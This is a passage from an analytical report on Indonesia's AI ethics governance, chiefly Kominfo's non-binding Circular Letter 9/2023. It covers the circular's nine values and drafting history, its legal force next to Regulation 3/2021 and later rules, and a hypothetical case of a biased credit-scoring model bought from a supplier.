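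Funding was another weakness. BPPT assigned institutions and years to the programmes in its roadmap, but no costs, and it wanted the coordinating organisation to run most of its programmes without state funds. According to Burhani and colleagues, the government allocated Rp26 trillion a year to research as a whole, which covers everything from nuclear physics to agriculture. In VOI's *Chairman Of Korika Prof. Hammam Riza Reveals AI Market In Indonesia Promises*, which cites market figures for 2024, Hammam was still complaining that it was unclear how much the government would allocate to the strategy's digital initiatives. His complaint is direct evidence that funding was unclear, but not that a lack of money stopped the ethics programmes, most of which needed officials' time and political attention more than large budgets.

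The pandemic probably drew some attention away from the strategy. It was at its worst in Indonesia in mid-2021, just as BRIN was taking over the agencies. But nobody involved in the strategy cites it as a reason for the delay, and parliament passed the data protection law soon afterwards.

A later explanation, given in Azhar's *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap*, is that the strategy struggled to keep up with generative AI after late 2022. That could explain why officials wanted to rewrite the text in 2023, but not why a draft from 2021 went unsigned for the year before ChatGPT appeared. KORIKA had turned to revising the strategy and hoped to finish before the February 2024 election, according to VOI's *CORIKA Targets Revision Of Artificial Intelligence Stranas Can Be Completed Before Election*.

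## What does the 2023 circular ask, and does it bind anyone?

While the draft presidential regulation was still unsigned, Kominfo wrote its own guidance, Circular Letter 9/2023 on AI ethics, which took less than four months from announcement to signature. In it, the ministry asks companies and public bodies to observe nine values but sets no penalty for ignoring them. However, AI programming firms, the circular's original audience, had had a binding duty to adopt an AI ethics policy since 2021.

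### From announcement to signature

Kominfo announced on 30 August 2023 that it was preparing a guideline, according to Mondaq's *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Personal data was an early concern. Deputy minister Nezar Patria told a data protection forum in Bali that anyone scraping the internet for training data must still follow the rules, according to ANTARA's *Ministry drafting AI use guidelines to protect personal data* (2023). In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an issue of the ministry's magazine Kominfo Next, Nezar named UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as the government's reference and cited approaches in Singapore, China and the European Union.

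Officials handed out a four-page draft of the circular on 27 November and discussed it with invited groups the same day, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia pursues local softer approach to AI regulation* (2023). By 5 December Nezar was already saying that it might come out the following week, according to Tempo's *Indonesia to Issue Circular on AI Code of Ethics This Month* (2023). Minister Budi Arie Setiadi signed the final version on 19 December and presented it three days later, VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2023) reported. Anyone who first saw the text at the discussion therefore had about three weeks to influence it.

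The draft circular was for firms registered under KBLI 62015, the business code for AI-based programming. The final version added public and private electronic system operators, a category that covers almost anyone who runs a website, app or platform for users in Indonesia, including government offices.

The draft listed six values: inclusivity, humanity, security, democracy, transparency, and credibility and accountability. Kominfo dropped democracy and added accessibility, personal data protection, sustainability and intellectual property. Dropping democracy is odd, since it is one of the five principles of Pancasila. "Humanity" may still include part of the idea, since it now covers respect for people's opinions.

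The draft asked companies to ensure that AI "does not replace human existence", which is hard to act on. The final version is more usable on this point because it says that nobody should let AI set policy or make decisions that concern humanity.

### The nine values

The circular has three parts, on the values, how to apply them, and responsibilities. InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI* reproduces the provisions, which come to this:

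| Value | What Kominfo asks |
|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Consider equality, justice and peace when producing information and innovations |
| Humanity | Respect human rights, social relations, beliefs and opinions |
| Security | Protect users and their data so that nobody suffers a loss |
| Accessibility | Give all users an equal right of access, without discrimination |
| Transparency | Be open about the data used, to prevent misuse |
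| Credibility and accountability | Make sure that information released to the public is trustworthy and that someone answers for it |
| Personal data protection | Follow the law |
| Sustainable development and environment | Consider the effects on people, the environment and other living things |
| Intellectual property | Follow the law |

Kominfo uses *harus* ("must") only for personal data and for the trustworthiness of published information. Elsewhere it mostly says that companies "need to consider" something. Under transparency, it says they "may" give entitled users access to information about how they handle data when developing AI. This disclosure is optional, and companies could generally make it without the circular.

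The intellectual property value refers companies to existing law, but *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm AHP, points out that Indonesia had no clear rules on using other people's works as training data, or on who is the author or owner of what an AI system generates.

On application, Kominfo wants companies to follow the codes of ethics that already apply to them. Developers should help educate the public about AI, including its ethical and social aspects. The seven responsibilities that follow are mostly general, such as protecting the public, preventing racism and other harm, and paying attention to risk and crisis management. Kominfo does not divide them between those who build a system and those who operate it, except that developers should provide information about their technology to prevent harm to users, the ministry or the public. It asks users only to help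 supervise.

AHP summarizes all this as a single requirement that companies and operators that do AI programming write and apply internal guidelines on AI ethics.

### What survived from the strategy

The circular shares many ethical themes with the 2020 strategy, including security, privacy, transparency, accountability and sustainability. This does not show that Kominfo worked from BPPT's chapter, because the UNESCO recommendation, by Nezar's account, covers many of the same themes, and the ministry's magazine mentions the strategy only in passing. The circular's nine values do not include Pancasila, on which BPPT based its whole scheme. The circular also omits BPPT's three forms of human oversight, and its closest equivalent is the clause about decisions that concern humanity.

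The circular drops the entire enforcement plan, including audits, the Ethics Commission and sanctions. It makes supervision a joint task of the government, operators and users, so a company can reasonably expect that nobody will do it. Kominfo does not specify an office to lead supervision or a way to complain.

The circular has a wider reach than the Ethics Commission in one respect. A bank that buys a finished AI product might have fallen outside the Commission's scope, but it almost certainly runs an electronic system, so Kominfo's circular addresses it.

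### Legal force

At the launch, Budi said that the circular was a guideline and was not legally binding. AI use remained subject to existing laws, such as the electronic information and transactions law and the Personal Data Protection Law. Antara reported that companies found violating the circular could still face sanctions under the applicable regulations. As with any circular, they would face sanctions only if they also broke one of those regulations.

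AHP's lawyers write that a circular binds only its specific addressees, which suggests that it does bind them. But they also report that the ministry accepts it has no real enforcement power until a binding AI regulation exists. The minister who signed the circular said it was not binding, and there is little reason to think otherwise.

Deputy minister Nezar thought the circular could still matter in court. In January 2024 he called it "soft regulation" that complements the two laws, according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Sebut Surat Edaran Tata Kelola AI Jadi Pelengkap UU ITE PDP* (2024). If a case involving AI came to trial, he said, following the ethical values would "blunt the judge's gavel", while violating them would sharpen it. A judge might well treat the circular as a description of what a careful company does, but no judge has to follow Nezar's prediction.

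A senior official suggested to AHP that Article 40A of the amended electronic transactions law was a stronger tool. The article makes the government responsible for a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem, and allows it to order operators to adjust their systems or take other specific actions. Operators must comply. Kominfo could therefore order a particular company to follow a value from the circular. The order would be binding under the statute, and the ministry could presumably issue it even if the circular did not exist.

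For AI programming firms, the most important rule is an older one. In April 2021, Kominfo's *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika Nomor 3 Tahun 2021* (2021) set licensing standards for a range of businesses, from courier agents to blockchain developers. Firms under KBLI 62015 had to:

- write and apply an internal policy on data and AI ethics;
- employ at least one expert who meets the national competence standard for data science;
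- present their innovations to the public, with due regard for privacy;
- report to the ministry every year by 30 April.

This regulation was binding, but the checks were light. Kominfo classed AI programming as medium-low risk, so firms only had to declare that they would meet the standard. Officials then evaluated the firms' reports and followed up on complaints.

The regulation also left open what an ethics policy should contain, and the circular fills that gap. The draft circular's first stated purpose, in nearly the same words as the regulation, was to guide companies in writing these internal policies. Both texts define AI as a form of programming that makes a computer process data carefully, a definition so broad that it might cover a payroll spreadsheet. The circular therefore began as something like a commentary on a licensing rule. A firm would break the regulation if it had no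 ethics policy, but it would apparently break no rule if its policy left out half of the nine values.

### An example: a credit score from a supplier

Suppose a lending app buys a credit-scoring model from an AI firm. The model gives low scores to everyone from one region because earlier borrowers there often failed to repay.

The circular addresses the AI firm because the firm falls under KBLI 62015, and the 2021 regulation already required it to have an ethics policy. The lender is a private electronic system operator, a category that Government Regulation 71/2019 defines to include businesses that run electronic systems. The November draft would not have covered the lender.

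It is unclear whether the final version covers a lender that only buys software. In ANTARA's *Kemenkominfo luncurkan pedoman etika AI*, Budi says the circular is for businesses and for AI programming at public and private operators, and such a lender does no programming. But the draft defined implementing AI to include using it. The broader reading seems more likely, because adding operators would otherwise have achieved little.

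On that reading, Kominfo asks both companies to prevent harm and manage risks, and asks the AI firm to provide information about its model. It also asks the lender not to let the model make decisions that concern humanity. It is unclear whether this covers a loan. AHP paraphrases the clause as saying that AI must not be the *sole* determinant of decisions about people's livelihoods, which would cover many loans, but the word "sole" is not in the circular. If AHP is right, having a loan officer approve every score after a quick glance might be enough to comply.

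If the companies ignore all this, any punishment has to come from another law, most likely the Personal Data Protection Law. In Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia*, lawyers at IABF explain that whoever deploys an AI system and decides why it processes personal data is fully accountable under that law. Here that is the lender, even though the AI firm built the model. The law bans unlawfully collecting, disclosing or using other people's data. Rejected applicants could also use their right to object to a decision based solely on automated processing.

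But if the lender obtained the data lawfully and an employee signs off each decision, the regional bias may break neither of these rules. Kominfo could then try to use Article 40A to order the lender to adjust its system. The applicants would also have trouble finding a body to oversee their data rights. *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Deradjat, Timur and colleagues, 2025) reports that Indonesia still had no data protection authority.

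### For and against a quick guide

The ministry defends its choice of a circular mainly on grounds of speed. In *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, Nandini, a legislative drafter at Komdigi (formerly Kominfo), answers a student's questions on behalf of its legal bureau. Nandini explains that the ministry chose a circular to fill a legal gap while slower, binding rules were on their way, and compares such guidance to a shock absorber. Indonesia's record supports the point about speed, since the strategy's presidential regulation had already been in preparation for more than two years when Kominfo signed the circular.

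AHP's lawyers also thought ethical guidelines were appropriate for the time being, because they guide developers without holding back a young industry. Wahyudi Djafar, the executive director of ELSAM, publicly supported the circular in January 2024, although a researcher at the same institute had criticised the strategy in 2020 for lacking safeguards. Wahyudi said Indonesia was taking the right steps in the right order, and that the circular could help protect citizens from the risks of AI.

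Experts told The Jakarta Post that they questioned the circular's soft, "local" approach because Indonesia is mainly a consumer of AI, not a pioneer. Their objection is serious because a country that imports most of its AI has to influence foreign suppliers, and an Indonesian ministry's ethical advice gives them little reason to change a product. Budi said the circular applied to foreign platforms operating in Indonesia, according to Djawanews' *Resmi Kominfo Terbitkan Surat Edaran Etika Kecerdasan Buatan*, but he had no penalty to enforce it.

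Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from the ministry itself. Nezar admitted in January 2024 that many people were asking Kominfo what the circular was for. The student who wrote to the ministry's lawyers thought it was about the use of AI in universities. Nandini says the circular has limited force and cannot replace binding rules, and justifies a new presidential regulation on AI ethics by saying that Indonesia has no national, systematic ethics guideline yet. If that is right, the ministry's own lawyers do not think the circular had provided one some two years after it was issued.

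The argument for issuing a circular quickly is strongest when binding rules soon follow, and here they did not. The circular has some value as guidance for a company that already wants to behave well, but less than it would have with a checklist.

### Whether it came first

Budi called the circular a first step towards binding regulation. It was not Indonesia's first AI governance instrument:

| Date | Instrument | For whom | Binding |
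|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | National AI strategy | Government bodies and others working on AI | No |
| April 2021 | Regulation 3/2021 | Firms under KBLI 62015 | Yes |
| 4 December 2023 | AI ethics guide of the financial regulator OJK | Financial technology companies | No |
| 19 December 2023 | Circular Letter 9/2023 | Firms under KBLI 62015; public and private operators | No |

OJK published its guide 15 days before Budi signed the circular, according to HBT's *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia*. OJK issued the guide with four industry associations as a basis for their codes of conduct. The guide is narrower than the circular but more detailed, with four principles and 37 supporting factors. It starts from Pancasila, as BPPT did. It also deals more directly with the lender in the example. Under the guide, a financial technology company should treat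 consumers without discrimination, keep a human in the loop, and be able to explain how it uses AI from input to output.

Regulation 3/2021 is the stronger reason not to call the circular the first. It imposed a binding duty concerning AI ethics more than two and a half years earlier, though only on one type of business and as part of a business licensing reform. The regulation was not one of the strategy's nine ethics and policy programmes. The circular can fairly be described as the first ministerial guidance devoted to AI ethics across all sectors.

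### The promised binding rules

Officials have changed their minds about the form of the binding rules. In December 2023, Budi spoke of a regulation coming soon, prepared in coordination with parliament, and called the circular a bridge to a comprehensive AI statute. A month later, Nezar said that Kominfo was planning a ministerial regulation on AI governance. In later answers, Nandini instead described two draft presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics, and said there was no plan to amend the electronic transactions law to cover AI.

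The roadmap came out in 2025 as a white paper, which has no more legal force than the 2020 strategy. A presidential regulation would make it binding. According to IABF's lawyers, a separate presidential regulation on AI, which would require AI products to carry a label, was complete and in its final stages in October 2025. Yet reports in October 2026 still described both regulations as in preparation, and there is no confirmation that the president signed either in November or early December. Nandini gives the roadmap's period as 2026–2029 in one place and 2025–2029 in another, which suggests the plan had already slipped by a year.

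In the meantime, Komdigi issued one binding rule, *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Digital Nomor 15 Tahun 2025* (2025), which the minister signed on 20 October 2025. It repeals Regulation 3/2021 and sets new licensing standards, but for AI firms it mostly continues the old duties: an ethics policy, a qualified expert, public presentations and a yearly report. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the report must now cover data management, security and governance. The regulation therefore hardly fulfils the promise of 2023. It also still uses the code 62015 for AI programming, although Indonesia's 2025 business classification gives that activity a new code, 62194.

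The trade ministry has gone further by imposing binding duties. Since 8 June 2026, Trade Regulation 19/2026 has required online businesses to tell consumers when they use AI to generate, display, recommend or promote goods and services, and to make sure that AI-generated information is accurate. Platforms must also have internal AI governance in proportion to the risks and a way for people to complain or have AI-generated information corrected. These duties apply only to electronic commerce, but they bind companies that use AI whether or not they program it, a group that the circular's wider list of addressees was meant to include. For banks, OJK issued guidance in April 2025 that it describes as a minimum benchmark.

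Civil society groups have asked for a system to report AI incidents. EngageMedia's *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (2026) proposes that reports establish whether AI played a role, how serious and widespread the harm was, and who was responsible or in control, so that regulators and companies can learn from the evidence. It counts anyone whom an AI system affects, directly or indirectly, as a user, which would include a rejected loan applicant who never knew that a model had scored them.
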